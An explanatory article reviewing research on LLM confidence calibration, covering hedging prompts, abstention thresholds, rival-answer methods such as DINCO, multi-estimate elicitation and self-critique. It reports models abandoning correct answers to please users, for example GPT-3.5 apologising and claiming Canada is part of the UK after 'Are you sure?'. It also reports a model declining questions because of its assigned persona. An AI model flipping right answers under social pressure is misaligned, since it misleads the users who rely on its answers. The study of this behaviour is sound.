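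The ratings of decisiveness are also imperfect. Liu and colleagues tried several judges and kept the one that agreed best with people. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.67 on short answers and 0.68 on longer texts.

To compare models, Liu and colleagues average faithfulness across levels of confidence, so that a model can't score high just because most of its questions were easy. With no instruction about uncertainty, the models' averages ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. They wrote almost everything decisively, even when their answers varied widely. The researchers then tried four short requests to express uncertainty. With the best prompt for each model and question set, the averages rose only to between 0.50 and 0.62. GPT-4o mini, for example, went from 0.45 to 0.52, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 0.41 to 0.61.

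The wording of the request made little difference. The models often stated low-confidence claims plainly and hedged high-confidence ones, and for most of them decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence. A generic request to express uncertainty therefore seems to have changed the style of the replies more than it helped the models hedge the right claims.

Liu and colleagues then added 12 other strategies to the basic request, some of which changed only style, and tested them on five models. Giving the model a persona raised the score by 0 to 0.05. Letting it use filler words to signal doubt raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08, while step-by-step instructions raised it by 0.01 to 0.07. Having the model answer and then revise helped two models, hurt two and left one unchanged. So on this measure, asking for more thought was not clearly better than allowing a more hesitant style.

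### What the metacognitive prompts added

The MetaFaith method uses a strong model to write system prompts, the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation. These prompts appeal to metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Some tell the answering model to reflect on its thoughts before it answers. Others describe it as very good at sensing when it is likely to be right. The most successful prompts combine this description with examples of uncertain language.

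GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote ten prompts of each kind, and differences in wording had little effect. The combined prompts raised average faithfulness across the ten question sets by up to 0.24 over the basic request. Liu and colleagues did not design the prompts to improve accuracy, and the prompts largely preserved it without improving it.

Liu and colleagues ran the most useful comparison on PopQA, the set of factual questions on which stated confidence did very badly. They removed the description of metacognition and kept the encouragement to use hedging language.

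| Model | Basic request | Hedging language only | Hedging language and metacognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

*Ranges show the averages for prompts written by the two different models.*

In Liu and colleagues' tests, hedging language alone produced about half to three quarters of the improvement over the basic request. The metacognitive framing, which they conclude is crucial, added some further improvement for every model. A developer could get much of the benefit by giving the model a list of phrases such as "probably" and "I'm not certain".

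Another weakness of the score is that a model can raise it by hedging every claim equally, without knowing which claims are doubtful. If a model's confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, stating every claim flatly gives an average faithfulness of 0.50, because the gap between 1 and the model's confidence averages 0.50. Wording every claim with a decisiveness of 0.5 cuts the average gap to 0.25 and raises the score to 0.75, which matches the best result in the table. The real replies may not have been so uniform, but the score can't rule it out. Separate hedging rates for each model's consistent and inconsistent claims would have shown whether the hedges were in the right places.

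In a separate test, people preferred replies written with the metacognitive prompts to those written with the basic request 83% of the time. This makes it less likely that the prompts merely added doubt to everything, which readers would presumably find annoying. But people can prefer a careful tone for its own sake, and the models that often grade such answers can have the same bias, so testing whether readers made better decisions would be more convincing.

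### Answer only if you are sure enough

Letting a model decline to answer spares the reader from deciding whether to use a hedged answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models guess partly because of how developers grade them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and declining earns none, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance.

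They propose putting a confidence threshold and a matching penalty in the question. For example, a prompt might read: "Answer only if you are more than 75% confident. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and 'I don't know' earns 0."

The penalty follows from the threshold. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, t the threshold and L the loss for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is

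p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Declining earns 0, so the penalty should make answering worth exactly 0 when p equals t:

t − (1 − t) × L = 0, which gives L = t / (1 − t)

A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. Under the 75% rule, a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering (0.6 − 0.4 × 3), while one that is 90% sure would gain 0.6 (0.9 − 0.1 × 3).

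This makes declining the best policy for an unsure model, but the model still needs an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right. To show how much this matters, we can assume that the model from the earlier examples, which is right on 60 of 100 questions, follows the 75% rule exactly, using the confidence it would otherwise have stated.

| Confidence behind the decision | Questions answered | Right / wrong | Accuracy on answered questions | Score |
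|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every question | 100 | 60 / 40 | 60% | −60 |
| 60% on every question | 0 | 0 / 0 | none answered | 0 |
| 90% on 50 questions (45 right), 30% on the other 50 (15 right) | 50 | 45 / 5 | 90% | +30 |
| 95% and 85% on the same two groups | 100 | 60 / 40 | 60% | −60 |

Only the model in the third row benefits from answering some questions and declining others. The second model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones, so the best it can do is decline every question. The fourth has the same discrimination as the third, but it is so overconfident that its confidence never falls below the threshold. A rule that the model applies to itself works only if the model has good discrimination and is calibrated near the threshold.

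A developer can avoid part of this problem by asking for a confidence number with every answer and applying the cutoff outside the model. By testing the fourth model on questions with known answers, the developer would find that it needs a cutoff of 90% instead of 75%. The developer can also change the cutoff later without asking the questions again.

### Do models decline when they should?

The largest early test is *AbstentionBench* (2025) by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, which covers 20 models and 20 sets of questions. Many of the questions have no good answer because the answer is unknown, or because the question rests on a false premise or omits essential information. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer such questions. Training models to reason made them worse at declining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written system prompt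 led models to decline more often, but Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that it did not fix the models' underlying inability to reason about uncertainty.

That tests whether a model recognises unanswerable questions, which differs from following a confidence threshold. A model should decline a question that has no answer whether the threshold is 50% or 90%. To test whether it follows the threshold, researchers need to ask the same answerable questions with several values of the threshold, t. A model that follows the rule and estimates its own accuracy well should answer fewer questions as t rises, and the answers it gives should be right more than t of the time. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and testers need only count right answers, wrong answers and refusals to measure it.

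Other results suggest that putting a threshold in the prompt may not be enough. The seven small models stated 95% confidence or more in over nine tenths of their replies, so they would almost never decline under a 90% threshold if they relied on the same judgment. In the MetaFaith experiments, models declined at most 5% of the time even when the prompt asked them to express uncertainty, so asking a model to hedge is no substitute for explicitly allowing it to decline. Models also sometimes decline for the wrong reason; for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused questions because its assigned persona was an expert in another field.

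### Fewer mistakes or more right answers

A model that is allowed to decline questions can be more accurate on the ones it answers while getting fewer right in total, as the selective model in the table above does. Declining only removes answers, so accuracy over all the questions can't rise unless the instruction also makes the model reason better.

OpenAI's article accompanying the paper by Kalai and colleagues gives a real example, although it compares two models rather than two prompts. On SimpleQA, the older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Accuracy on the questions answered was therefore about 24% for o4-mini and 46% for GPT-5-thinking-mini, which gave slightly fewer right answers but far fewer wrong ones.

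Kumar and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they applied a cutoff themselves. They kept only the causal links that a model proposed under at least four of the five prompt versions, which removed 44.7% of the larger models' links. The share of links that were correct rose from 25.0% to 33.1%. But the cutoff also removed some true links, and a score combining both effects barely changed, from 0.314 to 0.310.

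Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A wrong drug dose may be far worse than no answer, while someone brainstorming names for a cat loses little from a bad suggestion. The user or developer has to make this choice by setting the threshold t. Telling a model only to "admit when you don't know" leaves the choice to the model, which may count anything from a slight preference to near certainty as knowing.

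## Asking for several candidate answers before one is chosen

Asking a model for rival answers might lower its confidence for a better reason than instructing it to be cautious, which simply tells it to report a lower number. If two answers can't both be right, their probabilities can add up to at most 100%, so the more probability the model assigns to a rival, the less is left for its own answer.

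A model that rates one answer at a time can easily give competing answers confidences that add up to more than 100%, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, asked GPT-4.1 how many years a certain Mufti of Tunisia had served. It answered two, with 100% confidence, but the right answer is three. Asked about other numbers separately, it also gave 100% to seven of them and 80% to two more. Asking only about the model's own answer would not have revealed this inconsistency. Wang and Stengel-Eskin call this suggestibility, meaning that when a model has little information about a topic, it may assign a claim higher confidence just because the claim appears in the prompt.

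### Several guesses in one reply

The simplest remedy is Top-K prompting. Tian and colleagues asked the model for its K best guesses and the probability that each is correct, all in one reply. For the question about Rome and New York, two guesses cover every possibility, and a reply might be "Rome 0.8, New York 0.2".

This prompt doesn't require the probabilities to add up to 1. The sample reply in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) assigns three answers probabilities of 0.70, 0.30 and 0.20, which total 1.20. *BAS* (2026) uses a version that requires a total of 1. For open-ended questions, *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) also adds "None of the above", whose probability covers every answer the model leaves out.

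Tian and colleagues' results for Claude 2 show how the extra guesses can affect calibration. The second number in each cell is the ECE after temperature scaling, a correction similar to Platt scaling.

| ECE for Claude 2: as stated / after rescaling | One guess | Two guesses | Four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.072 / 0.071 | 0.049 / 0.054 | 0.072 / 0.063 |
| Science questions | 0.204 / 0.054 | 0.134 / 0.041 | 0.048 / 0.052 |
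| TruthfulQA | 0.345 / 0.115 | 0.359 / 0.085 | 0.274 / 0.075 |

On the science questions, asking for four guesses cut ECE by three quarters, but rescaling the confidence from a single guess reduced it almost as much. With four guesses, a score for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.776 to 0.711 on the same questions, and from 0.573 to 0.473 on TruthfulQA. That score also depends on accuracy, so part of the fall may come from worse answers.

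Later results are also mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse when asked for five guesses. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study in which models divided a total confidence of 1 among the candidate answers. This method lowered ECE and the Brier score on several question sets with a closed range of answers, especially for smaller models, but raised both for Qwen3-4B on a set of olympiad problems.

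One likely reason for the mixed results is that a model can make the probabilities in a list add up to 100% without changing its confidence in its main answer. If it would have given 90% when asked about that answer alone, it can keep the 90% and give the other candidates 5%, 3% and 2%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue that listing the candidates together therefore hides the contradictions that would have revealed the model's lack of knowledge.

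### Facts before the answer

An older method also has the model write more before giving its final answer, but it asks for facts instead of rival answers. In *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3 for relevant facts, then for their sources, then for its reasoning about them, and finally for an answer. They took the idea from research on people, who are less overconfident when they don't start reasoning from the first fact that comes to mind.

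The researchers report a 23.5% reduction in ECE, but their table shows a fall from 0.303 to 0.228, which is closer to 25%. Both ECE values are averages over two measures based on token probabilities. The researchers dropped stated confidence because it had done worst in an earlier comparison. Accuracy also rose, from 60.3% to 64.0%. Because GPT-3 was overconfident, this rise alone could account for up to half of the fall in ECE. A plain instruction to think step by step raised accuracy more, to 67.2%, but barely changed ECE.

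GPT-3 expressed doubt, such as "there is not yet sufficient evidence", on 8.8% of the questions with this method and on 3.9% with step-by-step reasoning. Only 25% of the doubtful answers were right, compared with 67% of the others. The doubts therefore look like a useful warning, although some of these answers said that the question couldn't be answered, which the scoring counts as wrong even if the model could have answered correctly.

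Zhao and colleagues also tried two methods that do involve several candidates. Both raised ECE, to 0.347 for a majority vote over ten answers and to 0.330 for a simulated discussion between experts. However, they measured confidence from the token probabilities of the final answer and ignored how many of the ten answers agreed, which is usually more informative.

### Asking about each rival separately

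Wang and Stengel-Eskin designed their method, Distractor-Normalized Coherence or DINCO, to bring the contradictions into the open. The machine learning conference ICLR published it in 2026. The central part has four steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. The tester collects rival answers from the same model. With access to token probabilities, these are other answers the model was likely to give. Without it, the tester uses a Top-K prompt and throws away the probabilities in the reply.
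3. The tester asks for the model's confidence in each answer separately, so that the model can't adjust one number to fit another.
4. The tester divides the confidence in the original answer by the total.

Suppose the model gives its own answer a confidence of 0.9 and two rival answers 0.8 and 0.7. The total is 2.4, so the method lowers the confidence in the model's answer to 0.9 / 2.4, or about 0.38. If the rivals had received only 0.05 and 0.02, the total would be 0.97. The method never divides by less than 1, so the confidence would stay at 0.9.

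The full formula also has to deal with rivals that overlap. With c₀ for the original answer, c for a rival and f for the confidence the model gives,

normalized confidence = f(c₀) / max(1, f(c₀) + Σ f(c) × u(c) × d(c))

The weight u(c) is smaller when other rivals mean the same thing as c. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the probabilities that each rival, including c itself, implies c. The weight d(c) is the probability that c and c₀ contradict each other, averaged over both orders of comparison. A small separate language model estimates these probabilities.

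One of the trivia questions shows why the weights are needed. When asked what a character in the James Bond film *The Living Daylights* kept in her cello case, Qwen3-8B answered "a gun" with about 100% confidence. It also gave about 100% to "a bomb", 99% to "a jar of pickles" and 100% to "a jar of pickled gherkins". The first weight cuts each of the two jars to about half, so together they count as one alternative. The second cuts "a secret weapon" to a tenth, because a gun could be a secret weapon. The weighted total was 5.91, which lowered the confidence in "a gun" to 17%.

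DINCO then averages this figure with self-consistency, the share of repeated answers that match the original:

final confidence = ½ × self-consistency + ½ × normalized confidence

If three of five new answers match the original, the share is 4/6, because the original also counts. With the normalized confidence of 0.38 from the first example, the final confidence is about 0.52.

### How well DINCO works

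The main tests used 1,000 trivia questions and gave each method that needs several replies about ten of them. These are the results when the models stated their confidence as a percentage:

| ECE / AUROC | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, one number | 0.310 / 0.791 | 0.364 / 0.697 | 0.226 / 0.773 | 0.311 / 0.731 |
| Ten guesses in one reply (Top-K) | 0.341 / 0.604 | 0.538 / 0.596 | 0.146 / 0.678 | 0.254 / 0.786 |
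| Self-consistency alone | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.233 / 0.780 | 0.065 / 0.808 | 0.303 / 0.713 |
| Confidence divided by the total | 0.232 / 0.870 | 0.069 / 0.812 | 0.183 / 0.825 | 0.267 / 0.787 |
| DINCO | 0.117 / 0.857 | 0.170 / 0.825 | 0.037 / 0.857 | 0.101 / 0.791 |

Top-K improved ECE on two of the four models, worsened it on the other two, and lowered AUROC on three. Dividing by the total, as DINCO does, improved both scores on every model and raised average AUROC from 0.75 to 0.82. Ordinary rescaling leaves AUROC unchanged, but DINCO's divisor varies by question and tends to be larger when the model's answer is wrong.

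The benefit of the division depends heavily on the weights. In a version of the test that measured Qwen3-8B's confidence from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", ECE was 0.240 without division and 0.171 with it. When the researchers removed the weights, ECE rose to 0.358 and AUROC fell below its starting value. A developer who adds up the confidence in every rival without weights, including rewordings, may therefore get a worse confidence score than the original.

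DINCO is also less impressive without token probabilities, which nearly all chatbot users can't see. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested it without them on SimpleQA, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. DINCO had a better ECE than self-consistency (0.161 against 0.220 for GPT-4.1, and 0.079 against 0.170 for Gemini), but a worse AUROC (0.605 against 0.750, and 0.697 against 0.748). The Mufti question suggests why. If GPT-4.1 gives nearly every rival answer 100%, dividing by the total yields a confidence of about one tenth, whichever answer it chose. Such low confidence is sensible on a hard test, but it does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

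With token probabilities, DINCO beat self-consistency on both scores for both models. The claim that ten DINCO calls outperform 100 repeated answers comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, on trivia. DINCO also worked on claims in biographies, where the tester asks the model to invent a plausible false version of each claim. There it cut the ECE of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence from 0.327 to 0.045.

### Several estimates of one number

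A related method prompts the model for several weighted estimates of the same quantity and averages them. Jhang (2026) tested this in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, using questions with numerical answers, usually probabilities. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol was given a description of a keen birdwatcher and prompted for the probability that he both drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Its single estimate was 2%. When prompted for five weighted estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

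The first stage covered GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of reasoning. Jhang published the plan in advance, including how large an effect had to be to matter. Only one of the 45 planned tests clearly exceeded that threshold, and the effect was harmful. When gpt-oss-120b was told that an event had happened and then had to say how likely it was, asking for five estimates increased its error by 10.7 points. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same change reduced the error by 4.2 points.

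A later preregistered stage tested the request for several estimates separately from the request for weights. It used four models without extended reasoning (Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 Super and Spark X2.6), so its results may not hold for the leading commercial models. In one task, the models updated a probability on new evidence. In the other, they combined the success rates of two groups, and Jhang checked whether the answer changed when the problem gave failure rates instead.

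| Average error, in percentage points | One estimate | Step-by-step arithmetic | Several estimates | Several estimates with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating on evidence | 5.05 | 0.76 | 7.75 | 10.51 |
| Combining two groups | 7.89 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Gap between success and failure wording | 9.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights raised the three errors by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points compared with asking for several estimates without weights. When Jhang took the replies that contained weights and compared the weighted average of the estimates with their plain average, the errors differed by less than 0.1 points. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from the models writing less accurate estimates when asked for weights.

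*From Imperfective Paradox to Moorean Absurdity* (2026) reports that the candidates were more spread out when the prompt asked for weights, which might explain this. The standard deviation of GPT-4o mini's candidates averaged 15.2 points when the prompt asked for weights and 6.6 when it didn't, and GPT-4.1 mini's averaged 22.3 and 7.9. If the right answer is near 0% or 100%, widely spread candidates can only pull the average towards the middle.

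Weighted estimates were 5.5 points worse than a single estimate on the first task and 5.8 points better on the second. The improvement on the second task came almost entirely from Gemma, whose error fell by 31.5 points, while the other three models got worse by 2.8 points on average. Step-by-step arithmetic beat every other prompt on both tasks, so it is a better first choice for problems of this kind than asking for more estimates.

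The weights can matter more for other models. In development data from the first stage, Claude Sonnet 5.5's error on probability problems was 0.9 points with its own weights and 5.9 with equal weights. The candidates it had given little weight were apparently far off.

### Why five estimates in one reply are not five opinions

Averaging helps when the errors differ, as it did for the students in Basel who made second guesses. If each estimate has a random error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n estimates has an error with variance

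(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If five estimates are independent and each has a standard deviation of 10 points, their average has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.9, that figure is about 9.6, so averaging barely reduces the spread, and it doesn't reduce an error that all five share.

When a model gives several estimates in one session, it writes each estimate after the first with the earlier ones already in its input. It may place the later numbers around the first one, as the birdwatcher estimates seem to be. The spread of the estimates also depends on the request, as the effect of asking for weights shows, so it doesn't measure only how unsure the model is. Using separate sessions prevents earlier estimates from influencing later ones, although the answers still come from the same training.

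Giving a best estimate before the list, rather than after it, doesn't reliably help either. In a small pilot with GPT-4o mini, this order cut the average error from 19.3 points to 7.3, but the comparison used only four problems. In Jhang's preregistered test on four other models, the average change was 0.2 points, well within the range of chance.

### The prompt, the arithmetic and the answer

Jhang's last experiment comes closest to separating the effect of the prompt from the effect of the arithmetic. The same four models gave probabilities for three options, exactly one of which could be true. Jhang then rescaled each set of three probabilities to total 100%.

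| How the models gave the three probabilities | Error before rescaling | Error after rescaling | Right option rated highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply, told to make them total 100% | 9.05 | 8.67 | 77.7% |
| One reply, no required total | 7.63 | 7.40 | 81.6% |
| Three separate calls | 8.44 | 6.96 | 80.1% |

Rescaling reduced error by 1.5 points for the separate calls, but by only 0.2 points for the single reply without a required total. This fits Wang and Stengel-Eskin's argument that asking separate questions reveals contradictions that stay hidden in a joint reply. Telling the model to make the numbers add up seems to have hurt slightly, though the difference was barely statistically significant. After rescaling, separate calls had no clear advantage over a single reply without a required total, so the extra calls may not be worthwhile when the options are few and already known.

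The differences in the last column could easily be due to chance, so there is no good evidence here that considering rival answers improves accuracy. DINCO can't improve it, because the method keeps the model's first answer and changes only the confidence. Switching answers might help, since on 408 of the 1,000 trivia questions, the answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to write differed from the one it rated most likely to be right. But the model also gives the jar of pickles a high rating, so a high rating is a weak reason to abandon an answer.

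Most of the reliable gain in calibration comes when the tester does arithmetic on confidence ratings from separate replies. The extra prompts supply the information for this, but the original confidence number changes only when the tester divides it. A chatbot user who only adds "list your three best guesses with probabilities" skips both the separate ratings and the division, and whether that list improves calibration depends on the model and the questions.

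## Asking a model to argue against its own answer

Asking for rival answers mostly changes how much confidence a tester assigns to an answer, but people who tell a model to argue against its own answer usually want a better answer. The model answers, argues against that answer, and then decides again.

### The procedure and three similar prompts

A model can answer a question, argue against its answer and confirm a final answer in one reply. The prompt in *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) asks for an answer with step-by-step reasoning, then requires the model to "argue against your own answer with a plausible counter-reasoning". The model then confirms a final answer and gives one confidence score for its original reasoning and another for the objection. A developer can also send the three steps as separate messages, so that the model finishes its answer before it sees the request for an objection.

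Three other prompts resemble this one, but the model has different text in its input when it makes its final decision.

| Prompt | Example | What the model has in its input when it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Argue the contrary | "Argue against your answer, then give your final answer." | Its first answer and a case against it |
| Bare challenge | "Are you sure?" | Its first answer and a hint of doubt, without a reason |
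| Neutral search for errors | "Review the answer carefully and report any serious problems you find." | Its first answer and a list of problems, or a statement that there are none |
| Argue every option | "Argue for and against each choice, then pick one." | Arguments on all sides, with no first answer |

A model can object to almost any answer, so an objection is not evidence of a mistake. A neutral search for problems, unlike a request for objections, can end with "no problems found". A bare challenge such as "Are you sure?" contains no argument, but people tend to ask it when they have doubts, so a model trained to please users may change its answer. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that such challenges lower accuracy, though it treats them as user feedback rather than self-criticism.

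### When a second decision helps

Let a be the model's initial accuracy, r the share of its wrong answers that it corrects, and w the share of its right answers that it abandons. After the second decision,

new accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)r

Subtracting a gives the net effect:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − aw

Suppose a is 0.8, r is 0.40 and w is 0.175. Out of 100 questions, the model first gets 80 right and 20 wrong. It then corrects 8 of the 20 wrong answers and abandons 14 of the 80 right ones, so accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. Accuracy falls even though the model is more than twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one, because it starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

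Accuracy stays the same when (1 − a)r = aw, which gives

break-even accuracy = r / (r + w)

In the example this is 0.40 / 0.575, or about 70%, so the same prompt would help a model that starts below 70% and harm one that starts above it. A critique has to be far more selective to help a model that already does well, because r has to be more than a / (1 − a) times as large as w. This ratio is 4 at 80% accuracy and 19 at 95%.

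Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived an equivalent formula and measured both rates for 11 models. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo the MMLU questions a second time, it corrected 49.6% of its wrong answers and abandoned only 11.6% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell, from 84.3% to 82.3%, because at those rates asking again lowers any starting accuracy above about 81%.

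More rounds don't solve the problem. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes that the model sees only its latest answer in each round and that the rates for each question are fixed. Under these assumptions, the chance that its answer is right converges to r / (r + w), the break-even value. With the rates in the example, accuracy would fall from 80% to 74%, then to about 71%, and settle near 70%.

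The rates also vary with question difficulty. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, five models without extended reasoning reviewed their own answers, improving 233 and worsening 342, for a net loss of 2.1 points. The loss was 2.6 points on easy questions and 1.1 on hard ones, where the models had fewer right answers to lose. In about 70% of the cases where a model abandoned a right answer, it had identified a problem that didn't exist. When a review succeeded, the model had usually caught a wrong formula, a calculation slip or a conceptual error.

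### Searching for errors without outside help

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence against self-correction. The researchers had models answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again with the review in context. Here are the results for two of their question sets.

| Model | School mathematics: first answer → one review → two reviews | Common-sense questions: first answer → one review → two reviews |
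|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% → 75.1% → 74.7% | 75.8% → 38.1% → 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% → 91.5% → 89.0% | 82.0% → 79.5% → 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% → 88.0% → 90.0% | 84.0% → 81.5% → 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% → 43.5% → 36.5% | 64.0% → 37.5% → 36.5% |

Every model ended below its starting accuracy. The researchers tested all the models except GPT-3.5 on only 200 questions per set, so GPT-4 Turbo's final losses amount to three questions on one set and two on another, and could be luck. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 lost too much accuracy on the common-sense questions for luck to explain it. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options in that set often look relevant, so asking a model to review its answer may push it towards one of them.

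Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction, and Huang and colleagues traced some of these to how the tests were run. Some researchers had used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right. This sets w to zero, so accuracy can't fall. With this stopping rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%.

Another paper's review prompt contained useful instructions that its original prompt lacked. On a task of writing text under set constraints, these prompts raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0 using seven model calls. When Huang and colleagues wrote a better first prompt, the model scored 81.8 in a single call, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

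They also tried three neutral wordings of the review request on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. Llama 2's accuracy in mathematics after one review ranged from 43.5% to 58.0% depending on the wording, but no wording raised accuracy above that of the first answers. None of the three told the model to argue for a different answer, so they test a neutral search for errors rather than devil's advocacy.

The 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues comes closer to a fair test because it compares a prompt that pushes the model to find errors with simply asking the question again. A fair test needs this second attempt without critique. The paper gives the two rates for Llama 3 8B under each prompt, and accuracy can be calculated from them with the formula.

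| Question set | First answer | Question asked again | Model told to find errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 71.0% | 78.1% | 69.1% |
| MMLU | 62.2% | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 62.3% | 64.8% | 57.5% |

*The last column is calculated from the published rates.*

Asking the question again improved the model's results on all three sets, while the critique prompt made them worse. In mathematics, the critique prompt corrected slightly more of the wrong answers than the repeated question did (47.9% against 44.9%), but it also turned more of the right answers wrong (22.3% against 8.3%). A third prompt, which stressed confidence in correct answers, reduced both rates. This evidence comes from one small model from 2024, but it compares the two methods directly and supports a second attempt over a critique.

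### "Are you sure?" and confidence

In *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the 817 questions of TruthfulQA in multiple-choice form and challenged its answers with a bare "Are you sure?" over ten rounds. Accuracy dropped from about 70% to about 45% after the first challenge and stayed low. In one example, the model correctly answered that Canada is independent of the United Kingdom, then apologised when challenged and answered that Canada is part of it.

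About 32.5% of all answers changed from right to wrong, and about 12.5% from wrong to right. These figures are rough and imply a slightly smaller drop than 25 points. GPT-3.5 therefore changed nearly half of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected about two fifths of its wrong answers. These rates are close, so the challenge did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Calibration also got worse. Krishna and colleagues found that ECE, computed from token confidence, rose from 0.17 to 0.30, and they describe the model as consistently overconfident. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so average confidence was about 87% before the challenge and 75% after it. The model therefore probably became less sure of its answers, but its accuracy fell about twice as much. They report no measure of discrimination, so it's unclear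 whether confidence became less useful for identifying mistakes.

Krishna and colleagues blame the apology. After "Are you sure?", every reply began with one, and a model that has just apologised for an error is likely to go on and change its answer. They tried two replacements for the challenge:

- Repeating the question cut the share of replies that began with an apology to 44%. Accuracy rose from 69.1% to 74.2% over the ten rounds.
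- Repeating the question and asking for more relevant facts cut that share to zero. Accuracy rose from 68.7% to 73.7%.

With both replacements, ECE changed much less from round to round than after the bare challenge. The apology can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy rose just as much with the repeated question, and many of those replies still contained an apology. Neither replacement prompts the model to object to its answer, so the gains are evidence for giving it another attempt or more facts. GPT-3.5 is also a very old model now.

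### A self-critique that raised accuracy by 7.2 points

The strongest result in favour of self-critique appears to come from Fan and colleagues. Using Gemini 2.0 Flash, they found that their self-critique prompt did better than a step-by-step prompt on all six question sets. The gain was largest on school mathematics problems, from 77.6% to 84.8%, and smallest on MMLU, from 88.3% to 89.2%.

These gains probably didn't come from the model changing its answer during the self-critique, because both sides of the comparison seem to include debates between several copies of the model. iMAD is a larger system, in which a small program checks the self-critique for signs of doubt and determines whether to start a debate. Fan and colleagues report the same 84.8% accuracy, and the same average number of tokens per question, for the complete system. Both figures also match on the other five sets. An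 ordinary step-by-step prompt without debates scored 71.3% on the mathematics problems, not 77.6%, so the lower figure in the comparison seems to include debates too.

The breakdown of the mathematics results supports the same conclusion. On 68.4% of the problems, the ordinary step-by-step answer was right and the system left it alone. On another 16.5%, the system held a debate that ended with the right answer. These add up to 84.9%, which matches the reported accuracy apart from rounding, and neither group includes answers that the model corrected through self-critique.

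The critique still seems to have helped the program choose which problems to debate, by giving it text to search for signs of hesitation, such as hedges and mentions of other options. That is a gain in discrimination, so a self-critique may be more useful as a warning about an answer than as a reason to replace it.

### Arguing every option first

In *Let's Argue Both Sides*, Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024) avoided the problem of a first answer by having the model argue before it chose. They prompted it to explain why each choice could be the answer and why it could not, then pick the choice with the strongest argument. In a second version, the model also had to state what each argument assumed. As a control, they prompted the model to think about each choice step by step. They tested nine models on nine tasks.

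At least one of the two versions beat the control in 47 of the 81 combinations, or 58%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because either version could beat the control. If all three prompts were equally good and their scores varied independently, at least one version would beat the control two thirds of the time. The two versions tended to score alike, which lowers that expected rate somewhat, but it remains above one half. The simpler version alone beat the control in 41 of the 81 combinations.

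The task made a large difference. Both versions beat the control on all nine models when judging the quality of arguments, where writing out arguments obviously helps, but on only one model when answering common-sense questions.

On TruthfulQA, arguing both sides raised GPT-4o mini's score on the open-ended version from 82.3% to 91.9% but lowered its score on the multiple-choice version from 65.5% to 56.4%. GPT-4o mini also graded the open-ended replies, including its own, so a grading bias toward longer or more balanced replies could explain part of the rise.

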